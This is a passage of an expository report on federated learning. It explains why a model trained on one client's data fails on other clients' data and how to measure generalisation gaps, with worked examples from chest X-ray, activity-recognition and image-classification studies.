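# Why a Network Trained on One Client's Data Fails on Other Clients' Data, and What Federated Training Adds

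## Clients, local training and federated averaging

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, such as hospitals, companies or phone owners, without any of them handing over their data. Each party trains the model on its own records, and a server combines the results. A party could also train a model alone, but such a model often works well on that party's data and badly on other parties' data. Whether federated training would fix this depends on why the model fails.

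*Enhancing domain generalization in the AI-based analysis of chest radiographs* (Tayebi Arasteh, Kuhl and colleagues, 2023) introduces a large federated study with a hypothetical example. A hospital trains a neural network to read chest X-rays from its intensive care unit, where patients lie on their backs and the beam passes through them from front to back (the anteroposterior or AP view). The network does well on new images from the same unit but fails at an outpatient clinic, where patients stand and the beam enters from behind (the posteroanterior or PA view). Although the example is hypothetical, the two views do produce different images. In the AP view, the heart is farther from the detector, so its shadow is larger. Fluid around the lungs spreads out behind a patient who is lying down and shows as a general haze, whereas in a standing patient it shows a curved edge, as Yayan (2026)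 explains in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*.

The hospital and the clinic are *clients*, which train on their own records and do not share them. Each has a *client distribution*, the probability distribution from which its examples and labels come. That distribution depends on the patients and on decisions about which records to keep. For *Application of deep learning methods in the classification of normal and pneumonia*, researchers at Mardin Training and Research Hospital kept 500 standing PA images from 2024 and left out all bedside images. Of the 500, 248 came from patients with pneumonia. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) used 21,834 test images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), of which 276, a little over 1%, carry the pneumonia label.

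A *feature* is a pattern in the input that a network can detect and use to predict the label, such as a white patch low in one lung. *Local training* means training on one client's data alone, without exchanging anything with other clients. *Pooled training* means gathering every client's data in one place and training one model on all of it. Privacy rules often forbid this, but federated methods are still usually compared with it, since they try to produce a comparable single model without gathering the data. The *global model* is the single model produced by federated averaging, which is described below.

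### What local and federated training minimise

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, so as to lower a *loss*: a number that grows as predictions get further from the labels. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, set the two objectives side by side. If client *k* holds $n_k$ examples, local training minimises the average loss over those examples:

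$$L_k(w) = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} \ell(w; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $x_i$ for an input, $y_i$ for its label and $\ell$ for the loss on that one example. The federated objective averages the same client losses, each in proportion to the client's share of all $N$ examples:

$$F(w) = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\, L_k(w)$$

The $n_k$ in each client's share cancels the $1/n_k$ in its average loss, so every example counts equally, whichever client holds it. $F$ is therefore the average loss over all $N$ examples. Pooled training minimises the same loss by a different procedure.

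The local objective measures loss only on the client's own data. Two models with the same loss on the hospital's bedside images therefore score equally, even if one is useless on images of standing patients. A model can also reach a low local loss without learning a useful feature. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes the extreme case of a client whose examples all have the same label. A model that always returns that label is perfect on that client's data.

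The federated objective covers the other clients, but only through an average. Suppose client A holds 100 examples and client B holds 300. One model has a loss of 0.5 on both. Another has a loss of 1.5 on A and 0.1 on B, which averages to (100 × 1.5 + 300 × 0.1) / 400 = 0.45. The second model is better under the federated objective, although its loss on A is three times as high. Weighting by data size is a choice. If both clients counted equally, the second model would average 0.8 and the first would be better. Chen and colleagues note that, in general, a client's excess loss (the loss above that of its own best model) can be as large as the average excess loss multiplied by $N/n_k$, which is 400/100 = 4 for A.

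Neither formula contains a term for an *unseen client*, one whose data played no part in training.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced federated averaging, or FedAvg, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), which appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2017 and also coined the term "federated learning". Others had already averaged separately trained models inside data centres. The Google group mainly wanted to train on phones, whose data are private and whose connections are slow, rather than to improve performance on other clients' data. Its main result was a 10- to 100-fold cut in the rounds of communication.

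The method repeats one round many times. Avent and colleagues break it into five steps:

1. The server selects some clients. With a handful of hospitals it can use all of them every time. With phones it typically picks between 50 and 5,000 that are idle, charging and on wi-fi.
2. The server sends each selected client the current global weights.
3. Each client trains that model on its own data for a while, usually for several steps, and ends up with its own altered copy.
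4. The clients send back their altered weights, or the changes to them, and the server averages these. In McMahan's version each client counts in proportion to its number of examples.
5. The average becomes the new global model, and the next round starts from it.

In a toy model with a single weight $w$, the prediction for every example is $w$ itself, and the loss is half the squared distance between $w$ and the true number. Client A has 100 numbers that average 6, and client B has 300 that average 2. With a step size of 0.5, one training step on all of a client's data moves $w$ halfway to that client's average. The server starts at 0, and each client takes two steps per round. Client A's weight goes from 0 to 3 to 4.5, and client B's from 0 to 1 to 1.5. The server then averages the two weights in proportion to each client's number of examples, which gives (100 × 4.5 + 300 × 1.5) / 400 =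 2.25, and sends that out for the second round.

| Round | Weight the server sends | A after two steps | B after two steps | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.50 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 5.06 | 2.06 | 2.81 |
| 3 | 2.81 | 5.20 | 2.20 | 2.95 |

The average approaches 3, the mean of all 400 numbers, which is also the result that pooled training would give. If the server weighted both clients equally, the average would approach 4. Training alone, A would converge to 6 and B to 2.

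A's own model, 6, has no avoidable loss on A's numbers and an avoidable loss of 8 on B's (half of 4²). The global model, 3, has an avoidable loss of 4.5 on A's numbers and 0.5 on B's. Averaged over all 400 examples, the global model is much better, with an avoidable loss of 1.5 against 6 for A's model, but on A's numbers it is clearly worse than the model A trained alone.

The toy example is easier than a real network because both clients' losses have the same curvature, so the rounds lead to the pooled answer. In a real network, several local steps can move the client models apart and leave their average away from the pooled answer, a problem called client drift. If each client instead takes a single step on all its data before averaging, the round is exactly one step of pooled training, as McMahan and colleagues show. Extra local steps reduce communication, but the round is then no longer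 equivalent to a pooled step.

The second step, sending every client the same weights, also affects how well averaging works. McMahan and colleagues trained two small digit recognisers on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their weights. The averaged network performed badly when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either original network.

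### Four ways in which clients differ

*Heterogeneity* is the degree to which client distributions differ. They can differ in several ways, which Avent and colleagues classify by the part of the distribution that changes from one client to the next.

Under *label skew*, clients differ in how common each class is. Photographs from Australia contain more kangaroos than photographs from Norway, though a kangaroo looks the same in both.

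Under *feature skew*, the same class looks different from one client to another. For example, two people write the same letter with different slants and strokes. Avent and colleagues call this "same label, different features" and keep "feature distribution skew" for clients whose inputs differ while the link from input to label stays the same. From here on, this report uses the definition in *Discovering Collaboration from Novelty* (2026), which is based on how each class looks.

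Clients can also hold different amounts of data, as A and B did above. One phone owner types all day and another sends two messages a week.

Last, the same input can have different labels on different clients. Suppose one client labels a handwritten digit "1" if it is odd, and another labels it "1" if it is five or more. A picture of a 3 then gets a "1" from the first client and a "0" from the second. No single model that receives only the picture can label it correctly for both clients, however much data it trains on. Real cases are milder, such as people who finish the same sentence with different words.

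Real clients differ in several of these ways at once. In the test sets that Chapagai and colleagues used, about 2% of the NIH images are labelled with edema (fluid in the lungs), against 17% of those from Stanford Hospital. AP views make up 38% of the NIH images and 84% of the Stanford images with a recorded view. The labelling rule differs too, because software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, whereas panels of three or five radiologists agreed on the Stanford labels. Even the contrast between bedside (AP) and standing (PA) images involves more than one kind of difference. In 112,104 NIH images, Yayan found that the odds of a label of consolidation (lung tissue that has filled with fluid or other matter) were 3.3 times higher in AP views than in PA views, after adjusting for age and sex. Some of that may come from how the view makes lungs look, and some surely comes from sicker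 patients having their X-rays taken in bed, but these data cannot separate the two.

Researchers usually make artificial clients by dividing an ordinary dataset by label. *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* (Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues, 2021) compared that approach with a division by writer on a set of handwritten digits. The division by label made the clients' class mixes more unequal, yet the global model did about as well on unseen clients as on those it had trained on. With the division by writer, it did clearly worse on unseen clients. An experiment with label skew alone can therefore make unseen clients look easier than they are.

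### Two senses of "generalise"

In machine learning, generalising usually means doing well on new examples from the distribution that supplied the training data. The hospital's network generalises in this sense, since it reads new bedside images well. Generalising can also mean doing well on other distributions, and the network fails at this. Good performance in the first sense is very weak evidence of good performance in the second. Some experiments now report both for each model, including those in *Local Performance vs. Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025).

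For a locally trained model, every other client counts as an "other distribution". A global model is trained on data from all the participating clients, so the hard test is a client that did not take part. Yuan and colleagues treat data as the product of two draws, first a client from a population of clients, then examples from that client's distribution. Their *out-of-sample gap* is the expected loss on new examples from participating clients minus the loss on those clients' training examples. Their *participation gap* is the expected loss on clients from the whole population minus the expected loss on new examples from the participating ones. If all clients have the same distribution and count equally, the participation gap is zero and only the out-of-sample gap remains. *A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning* (Filatrella, Thobaben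 and Skoglund, 2026) extends this framework to more than two draws, for instance a cluster of clients, then a client within it, then that client's examples.

How much worse a network performs on another client's data depends on the measure. Chapagai and colleagues trained a network on NIH images and scored it by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). Across eight findings, AUROC fell from 0.857 on new NIH images to 0.824 at Stanford. A working system also needs a threshold above which it flags a finding. With the threshold set at NIH, the network flagged 42% of the images with edema at NIH but only one of 121 at Stanford. On images from two hospitals in Hanoi, AUROC was higher than at NIH (0.893 against 0.829 on the ten findings the sites shared), which Chapagai and colleagues attribute to cleaner labels in Hanoi.

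Those sites differed in their mix of AP and PA views, among other things. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, removed that difference by using only PA images. They trained seven kinds of network on each of four large public collections and tested each trained network on the other three. Performance still fell substantially on the other collections, most of all on scores that depend on the share of flagged cases that are false alarms.

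## Measuring how a client's model does on other clients' data

A client usually tests its model on its own data, which cannot show a drop in performance on other clients' data. To measure the drop, the client needs test data from those clients. To judge whether federated training would help, it also needs other models to compare with, because a score of 60% on their data could be poor or the best any model reaches.

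### Filling in a grid of models and test sets

Every client sets aside part of its data, often 20%, and never trains on it. *Own-data accuracy* is a model's accuracy on held-out data from the client that trained it. *All-clients accuracy* is its accuracy on the held-out data of all clients combined. If there are enough clients, one or more should stay out of training completely and serve as unseen clients.

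The grid includes four kinds of model: each client's local model, the global model, the fine-tuned models and, where privacy rules allow it, a pooled model. *Local fine-tuning* means training the global model further on one client's data, so each client gets its own version.

The test data can stay with the clients. Each client runs a model on its held-out examples and reports how many answers were right, and adding up these counts gives the accuracy across all clients. This does not work for AUROC, because a combined AUROC compares positive cases at one client with negative cases at another, so each client should report its own AUROC. Testing a local model this way means sending it to the other clients. Since weights can reveal something about the training data, a cautious client may prefer to test its model on a public dataset from elsewhere.

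With few clients, all-clients accuracy overstates how well a local model does on other clients' data, because the combined test set includes the client's own data. Suppose three clients hold equally many test examples, and client A's model scores 90% on A's data and 60% on the combined set. Its accuracy on the other two clients' data is then 45%, since (90 + 45 + 45) / 3 = 60. With 100 clients, the overstatement is negligible.

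The useful numbers are differences between cells of the grid, and each comparison should change only the model or only the test set.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Local model: own data against all clients' data | How much worse the client's model does away from home |
| Local against global model, both on own data | What the client itself gains or loses by using the global model |
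| Local against fine-tuned models, both on all clients' data | How much wider coverage is left after fine-tuning |
| Global against pooled model, both on all clients' data | The cost of averaging weights instead of gathering the data |
| Global model: training data against held-out data from the same clients | The out-of-sample gap |
| Global model: held-out data from participating clients against unseen clients | The participation gap |

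### The out-of-sample gap and the participation gap

The gaps in the last two rows are those of Yuan and colleagues, and they can be written as formulas. As before, $L_k(w)$ is the average loss on client $k$'s training examples. Let $R_k(w)$ be the expected loss on new examples from that client's distribution. If $K$ clients take part and all count equally, then

$$\text{out-of-sample gap} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k(w) \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_k(w)$$

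$$\text{participation gap} = \mathbb{E}_c\,[R_c(w)] \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k(w)$$

where $\mathbb{E}_c$ is the average over the whole population of clients. When the two gaps are added, the average of the $R_k$ cancels, which leaves the expected loss at a random client minus the average training loss. For a local model $K$ is 1, and the participation gap is the expected loss across the population minus the expected loss at home.

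Yuan and colleagues estimate both gaps by holding out some of the clients, for example 20%, and then 20% of the examples at each remaining client. Most earlier studies made only one of these splits, which is not enough to measure the participation gap. On a set of handwritten digits and letters, the global model's accuracy was 91.8% on the training data, 86.3% on held-out characters from the same writers and 85.4% on characters from new writers. The out-of-sample gap was therefore 5.5 points and the participation gap 0.9 points.

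Across six image and text tasks, the participation gap of the global model ranged from 0.3 to 3.0 points. Pooled training also produced a gap, of 0.4 to 4.3 points, so gathering the data in one place does not remove it. The gap tended to shrink as more clients took part, so these figures are a poor guide for a federation of five hospitals. The figures are also averages, and unseen clients tended to have a longer tail of low scores. Yuan and colleagues advise reporting the spread across clients as well as the mean.

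For the same total amount of data, training on many small clients works better than training on a few large ones. In one experiment, Yuan and colleagues kept the total fixed and spread it over more and more writers, from 5% of them with 128 examples each to 80% with 8 each. Accuracy rose for both participating and new writers. *Generalization in Federated Learning* (Wang, Long and Mao, 2025) supports this with a theoretical result. It proves upper bounds on both gaps when training is differentially private, meaning that there is a formal limit on how much the trained model can reveal about its training data. At a fixed level of privacy, the bound on the participation gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ and the bound on the out-of-sample gap in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $K$ is the number of clients and $n$ is the number of examples per client. Four times as many clients would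 therefore halve the bound on the participation gap, while four times as many examples from the same clients would not change it.

When a dataset has no natural division into clients, researchers can still measure this gap by dividing the data by appearance instead of by label. Yuan and colleagues used a pretrained network to group similar-looking images within each class, then matched groups from different classes to form clients. On two photograph datasets, this revealed a participation gap that dividing by label had hidden.

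### When clients lack whole classes

In *Local Performance vs. Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Hussaini, Theiß and Stein tested clients' models on other clients' data, using 100 clients. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They divided each dataset among the clients in several ways, including giving every client the same distribution, giving each a random mixture of the ten classes, and, in the most extreme case, giving each only two classes. They then ran 100 rounds of federated averaging and tested the global model both as the clients received it and after five passes of training on each client's own data. They repeated each experiment three times.

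Each cell below gives own-data accuracy and then all-clients accuracy, in percent, averaged over the clients.

| Division | Local models | Global model as received | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, identical distributions | 92.8 / 92.8 | 98.7 / 98.7 | 98.1 / 98.0 |
| MNIST, two digits per client | 99.1 / 19.6 | 85.7 / 85.8 | 99.4 / 30.0 |
| CIFAR-10, identical distributions | 36.2 / 36.2 | 64.8 / 64.8 | 58.8 / 59.1 |
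| CIFAR-10, random mixtures | 48.4 / 31.3 | 62.3 / 62.3 | 64.9 / 49.6 |
| CIFAR-10, two classes per client | 85.7 / 17.0 | 31.1 / 31.1 | 88.0 / 17.5 |

With two digits per client, the local models scored 99.1% on their own data and 19.6% on all clients' data combined. The second score is close to the highest possible. A model trained only on 3s and 7s labels every image as a 3 or a 7, for reasons explained in the next section. The other eight digits make up about 80% of the combined test set, so even a model that recognised its own two digits perfectly would score only about 20%.

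This ceiling is the share of the combined test set that belongs to classes the client has. How close a model comes to it helps identify the cause of the drop. A score of 19.6 out of a possible 20 means that the local models correctly classified about 98% of the images of their own two digits, although nearly all of those images came from other clients. On CIFAR-10, the local models scored 17.0 out of 20, which is 85% and close to their 85.7% accuracy on their own data. Missing classes therefore explain almost the whole drop, as expected, because all the images came from one dataset and a cat looked much the same at every client.

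When the distributions are identical, neither missing classes nor differences in appearance can affect the results. The local MNIST models scored 92.8% on both test sets, while federated averaging reached 98.7%. Only a shortage of data can explain the difference, since each local model was trained on about a hundredth of the images. On CIFAR-10, which is harder, the same shortage lowered accuracy by almost 29 points.

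With two digits per client, fine-tuning the global model raised its accuracy on a client's own data from 85.7% to 99.4% but cut its accuracy on all clients' data from 85.8% to 30.0%. With two photograph classes per client, the fine-tuned models were only slightly more accurate than local ones, scoring 88.0% against 85.7% on own data and 17.5% against 17.0% on all clients' data. With random mixtures, much more of the benefit of federated training remained after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models beat the local ones by 16.5 points on own data and by 18.3 points on all clients' data.

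Own-data accuracy can mislead when compared across divisions, because the task is much easier when each client has fewer classes. Local CIFAR-10 models get 85.7% with two classes per client and 36.2% with ten, but random guessing between two classes already gets 50%. For the same reason, it is unwise to add own-data accuracy to accuracy on everyone's data, as Hussaini and colleagues do to get one overall score. With two CIFAR-10 classes per client, local training scores 102.7 and the global model 62.1, even though the global model is nearly twice as accurate on everyone's data.

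The grid doesn't include a model trained on pooled data. Every client whose data went into the combined test set also took part in training, so these results can't measure the participation gap.

### When every client has every class

A study of activity recognition includes the pooled model, and its clients differ in a way that the ceiling cannot explain. De Luna, Peretti and colleagues (2026), in *FedAvg for HAR*, treated 15 people as 15 clients. Each person had worn motion sensors on seven parts of the body while walking, running, sitting, standing, lying, jumping, and climbing stairs up and down. The task was to identify which of these eight activities a short stretch of accelerometer data came from. Each client trained on 80% of its data, and the remaining 20% served as the test set.

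Each of the 15 local models beat the pooled model on its own client's data, but scored only between 0.3 and 0.6 on all clients' data, where the global model scored 0.81 and the pooled model 0.89. Everyone had performed the same activities, so missing activities did not keep any local model from scoring 1. A general shortage of data is also an unlikely cause, because it would have lowered the models' scores on their own clients' data too. The remaining explanation is feature skew, meaning that people move differently.

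On all clients' data, the fine-tuned models had accuracies between 0.55 and 0.7, compared with 0.3 to 0.6 for the local models. Federation therefore helps, though the global model without any fine-tuning does better than either. De Luna and colleagues argue that clients gain from federation by comparing the fine-tuned models' accuracy on their own clients' data, which is above 0.8, with the local models' accuracy on all clients' data. This comparison greatly overstates the gain because it uses different test sets, and local models would also score well on their own clients' data.

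De Luna and colleagues used accuracy on the test data to decide when to stop training the pooled and local models, which tends to make those models' scores a little too high. This may explain part of the pooled model's 0.08 lead over the global model. The test data was also new data from the same people the global model trained on, so its accuracy could be lower than 0.81 for other people.

Before training, De Luna and colleagues removed one activity from each person's data, rotating through the eight activities so that only one or two of the 15 people lacked any given one. They then tested each client's models on the activity it had lost. The local models scored zero because they had no examples of it to learn from. For all 15 people, the global model did better on the missing activity than that person's fine-tuned model. De Luna and colleagues suggest that a client could keep a copy of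 the global model from before fine-tuning and use it to screen for unusual classes.

The global model also did much better than the pooled model on the missing activities, although the pooled model scored higher on the ordinary test set (0.90 against 0.82). De Luna and colleagues take this as a sign that federated averaging generalises better. The result is surprising, but it comes from one small dataset, and they did not test why it happened. They also observed that the global model often did better on the missing activity than on average. This is weaker evidence, because each client's test contained only one activity and some activities are easier to recognise than others.

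### Rare classes, missing classes and the worst-off clients

Most clients have plenty of examples of some classes, few of others and none of the rest, so a single accuracy figure is a poor measure of how well a model does on the classes they seldom see. In *Is High Local Accuracy Enough?*, Lin, Qi and colleagues (2026) show how badly own-data accuracy can mislead in this case. They divided CIFAR-10 among 20 clients, first with strong label skew and then with extreme label skew. As the skew grew, the own-data accuracy of FedLog, a method that gives each client its own model, rose from 76.8% to 88.9%, while its accuracy on a test set with equal numbers from every class fell from 29.3% to 19.5%. Seven other methods showed the same pattern.

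A client's own test set contains mostly the classes that are most common in that client's data. As the data concentrate on fewer classes, the test gets easier and covers less of what the model might be given from other clients.

Lin and colleagues propose a protocol that tests each client's final model in several ways:

- on the client's own test data;
- on a shared test set in which every class has equal weight;
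- on the classes that the client never saw in training, using images from the shared set;
- on the client's two rarest classes, meaning those with the fewest training examples but at least one.

For own data, unseen classes and rare classes, they also report the average score of the lowest-scoring quarter of clients. Their final measure, F@25, takes each client's lowest score among the three and averages those over the lowest-scoring quarter.

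F@25 can reveal failures that separate worst-quarter averages understate. Suppose there are eight clients, so the worst-off quarter is two clients. Client A gets nothing right on its unseen classes, client B gets nothing right on its rare classes, and every other score is 60%. The worst-quarter average is 30% for unseen classes, 30% for rare classes and 60% for own data, but F@25 is zero because two clients each have a model that fails completely on one of these measures. In the experiment with extreme skew, FedLog and two similar methods scored between 87% and 89% on own data but had an F@25 of zero. The plain global model from federated averaging scored only 44.8% on own data, but its F@25 was 21.8%.

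The protocol also measures how fine-tuning affects accuracy beyond a client's own data. Lin and colleagues tested it on overhead images of the ground, with 15 classes, 135 clients and eight source datasets, so the data has sensor and regional differences as well as label skew. Fine-tuning the whole of one model, FedETF, raised own-data accuracy from 60.0% to 75.7%, but accuracy fell from 60.6% to 35.4% on the class-balanced set and from 59.3% to 17.0% on classes the client had never seen. With another method, pFedGM, they adapted only the final classifier, and accuracy on unseen classes still fell from 52.5% to 10.1%.

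Lin and colleagues designed the protocol alongside their own method, which scores highest on the broader measures. On CIFAR-10 with extreme skew, however, its own-data accuracy is 15.6 points below the best. Whether the broader measures or own-data accuracy matter more depends on the client. A clinic that sees the same few conditions year after year may reasonably prefer the model with the higher own-data score. The protocol uses "unseen" to refer to classes. None of its measures involves an unseen client, so it complements the participation gap but does not replace it.

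### Errors that spoil the measurement

Own-data accuracy is only as reliable as the split between training and test data, and a common error is to put data from the same person in both. *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods* (Pebrianto, 2026) tested the same network on smartphone motion data, first with each person's data kept entirely in one set and then with the data split at random. The random split raised macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights rare and common classes equally, by 0.033 on a dataset with 30 people and by 0.093 on one with 89.

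Sometimes the duplicate is hard to spot. *IMU-Bench* (2026) reports that in one public set of wrist-sensor recordings, test participant 48 is an exact copy of training participant 46. Every model the benchmark's team trained was most accurate on that participant, at 0.88 to 1.00, compared with 0.38 to 0.88 on the other five people in the test set. Such copies are not unusual. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) audits the UCR archive, a collection of 128 datasets used to compare time-series classifiers, and reports that 17 of them have exact copies of training examples in the test set. In one, copies make up 37% of the test set.

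Sensor data bring a further problem, because researchers usually cut a long recording into short, overlapping windows. If each window has 700 measurements and the next one starts one measurement later, the two share 699 of the 700. A random split then puts near-copies of most test windows into the training set. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) reports that, under random splits, reducing the overlap by starting a new window every 100 measurements instead of every 2 lowered the typical macro precision (the share of each class's predictions that are correct, averaged over the classes) by 0.256.

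Overlapping windows also make a test result look more certain than it is. *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (2026) points out that 75% overlap gives about four times as many test windows per recording as no overlap, but not four times as much evidence. This is true even when researchers keep each person's data entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. For estimating how well a model will work for a new person, a test on 15 people is closer to 15 observations than to thousands.

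The right split between training and test data depends on what the client is. A hospital measuring accuracy on its own data should put each patient entirely in one set or the other, since its future patients will mostly be new. When the client is one person with a phone, the test data have to come from that person and should come from a later recording than the training data. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* found 24 datasets whose split does not suit their task. One is for recognising which of five people made a hand movement, but each person had only one recording session, and the split puts parts of that session in both sets. De Luna and colleagues' own-data scores have a similar weakness, because their training and test data come from the same recordings, most of them about ten minutes long.

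*Take it Personally* (2026), a study of detecting emotions from a pulse sensor, avoids this. It divides each person's data by whole days and tests on the later days. It compares a model trained only on other people (the unseen-client case), a model trained on other people plus the test person's early days (pooled training), and a model trained on those early days alone (local training). All three are tested on the same days, so only the training data change.

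Even with a fair data split, a comparison can be unfair if one method gets better training settings, such as the step size, than another. *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm* (2026) warns that comparisons without tuning may favour whichever method happens to suit the defaults. Hussaini and colleagues did no tuning, and one of their results suggests how much this can matter. They compared federated averaging with APFL, which gives each client a mixture of a global and a local model. On CIFAR-10 with random mixtures of classes, APFL's own-data accuracy was 72.8% with 10 clients but 13.5% with 100, hardly better than the 10% expected from guessing. They acknowledge that APFL may have needed different settings.

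## What local training learns, misses and memorises

A local model can fit its own client's data perfectly and still fail on other clients' data, because gradient descent only strengthens features that occur in the training inputs. It can also fail on new data from its own client if it fitted the training examples by memorising their accidental details. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Convergence and Generalization in Federated Learning through Feature Learning Theory*, built a theoretical model simple enough to follow both failures step by step. It uses artificial data and a network with only two layers, but the algebra shows which parts of the weights a client's data can change.

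### A model with one signal per client

In this model, every input consists of two patches, like two regions of an image. One patch contains $y\mu_k$, where $y$ is the label, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $\mu_k$ is the *signal vector* of client $k$, a fixed list of $d$ numbers. Examples with label +1 therefore contain $\mu_k$, and examples with label −1 contain $-\mu_k$. The other patch contains a *noise vector* $\xi$, which is $d$ random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, drawn separately for each example and independently of its label. On a chest X-ray, the signal would be the mark that pneumonia leaves on the lung, and the noise would be details particular to that patient, such as the exact shape of the ribs.

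Two vectors are *orthogonal* if their inner product (the sum of the products of their matching entries) is zero. In the model, any two clients have either the same signal vector or orthogonal ones, and the noise is orthogonal to every signal. Each client has equal shares of both labels, so clients with different signals differ only by feature skew.

Real data can come fairly close to this. *Heterogeneity Matters even More in Distributed Learning* (2025) describes two clients that must classify handwritten digits as odd or even. In the extreme version, one client has only the digits 4 to 7 and the other only 0 to 3. Half of each client's images show odd digits, but these are 5s and 7s for the first client and 1s and 3s for the second.

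The network has $2m$ *filters*. Each filter is a list of $d$ weights, and its response to a patch is its inner product with that patch, or zero if the inner product is negative. Half of the filters (those with $j=+1$) vote for the label +1 and the other half ($j=-1$) vote for −1. The output is the difference between the two average votes:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=\pm 1}\sum_{r=1}^{m} j\Big(\big[\langle w_{j,r},\,y\mu_k\rangle\big]_+ +\big[\langle w_{j,r},\,\xi\rangle\big]_+\Big)$$

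Here $w_{j,r}$ is the $r$-th filter in group $j$, $\langle a,b\rangle$ is the inner product of $a$ and $b$, and $[z]_+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The network predicts +1 if $f(x)$ is positive and −1 if it is negative. The filters start at small random values. Each step of gradient descent then adjusts them to lower the average loss $\log(1+e^{-yf(x)})$ over all $n$ of the client's examples.

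### Training moves the weights only along the training inputs

A gradient step depends on how the loss changes with the output and how the output changes with a filter. The loss changes with the output at the rate $-y_i g_i$, where $g_i = 1/(1+e^{y_i f(x_i)})$. This number is close to 1 when the network is confidently wrong about example $i$ and close to 0 when it is confidently right. The output changes with a filter at the rate $j/m$ times the patch, provided the filter's response to that patch is positive. Multiplying the two rates and averaging over the examples gives the step:

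$$w_{j,r}\;\leftarrow\; w_{j,r}+\frac{\eta}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\big(a_i\, j\,\mu_k + b_i\, j\,y_i\,\xi_i\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $a_i$ is 1 if the filter responds to the signal patch of example $i$ and 0 if it does not, and $b_i$ is defined the same way for the noise patch. In the signal term, the label appears once in the patch and once in the loss, and $y_i \times y_i = 1$, so all the examples push the filter in the same direction, along $\mu_k$. In the noise term, each example pushes the filter along its own noise vector.

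Every step adds only multiples of $\mu_k$ and of the training noise vectors. After $t$ steps a filter is therefore still its initial value plus such multiples:

$$w^{(t)}_{j,r}=w^{(0)}_{j,r}+ j\,\gamma\,\frac{\mu_k}{\|\mu_k\|^2}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i\,\frac{\xi_i}{\|\xi_i\|^2}$$

where $\|\mu_k\|$ is the length of $\mu_k$. This split first appeared in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), and Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, extended the analysis to the kind of filter used here. The coefficient $\gamma$ measures how much of the signal the filter has learned. Each $\rho_i$ measures how far the filter has memorised the noise of example $i$. Both start at zero.

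Huang and colleagues keep a separate signal coefficient for every client. If $\gamma_{k,k'}$ is the coefficient of client $k'$'s signal in client $k$'s filter, a step of local training changes it as follows:

$$\gamma_{k,k'}\;\leftarrow\;\gamma_{k,k'}+\frac{\eta}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i a_i\,\|\mu_k\|^2\;\mathbf{1}(k'=k)$$

The last factor is 1 if $k'$ is client $k$ and 0 otherwise, so local training raises the coefficient of the client's own signal and leaves the others at zero. The other coefficients can change only when clients average their weights.

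### Testing on a client with a different signal

Suppose client A trains alone and client B, whose signal is orthogonal to A's, tests the result. A filter's response to B's signal patch depends on this inner product:

$$\langle w^{(t)},\,y\mu_B\rangle=\langle w^{(0)},\,y\mu_B\rangle+0+0$$

The first zero arises because $\mu_A$ is orthogonal to $\mu_B$, and the second because the noise is orthogonal to every signal. After any amount of training, the filter responds to B's signal exactly as it did at its random initialisation. Its response to the noise patch changes, since new noise overlaps a little with the memorised noise, but that response is unrelated to the label.

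The output on B's data is therefore the response to fresh noise plus a very small contribution left over from the initial weights. B's labels are +1 and −1 with equal probability, so a prediction unrelated to the label is wrong half the time. Depending on the random start, the leftover contribution can move the error slightly above or below one half. Averaged over random starts, the error is exactly one half, because a start with the opposite weights along $\mu_B$ is equally likely and has the opposite effect.

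This conclusion is an inference from the set-up. Huang and colleagues' theorem concerns error on the client's own distribution, and they do not state a result for a local model on another client's data. The inference is short, though, and holds however much data A has. Even if A had a million examples and its model were perfectly accurate on A's data, its error on B's data would still be about one half.

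Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, prove a related result for a two-layer network after a single gradient step. When the numbers of examples, input dimensions and filters are all large, the trained features split into two parts. One comes from the random initial weights. The other depends on an input only through its inner products with a few directions, each being the difference between the summed training inputs of two classes. If two inputs are orthogonal to all these directions, only the random features can tell them apart. Those features separate inputs weakly, so a new classifier trained on them could beat chance. Huang's network cannot use them because its output layer is fixed.

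### Fitting the training data through noise

In their main simulation, Huang and colleagues gave each client 100 training examples, with a signal of length 2, noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $d=1000$. The network had 50 filters for each label, and the step size was 1. A signal patch thus had a squared length of 4 and a noise patch had one of about $\sigma^2 d = 1000$, which gives noise a large advantage early in training.

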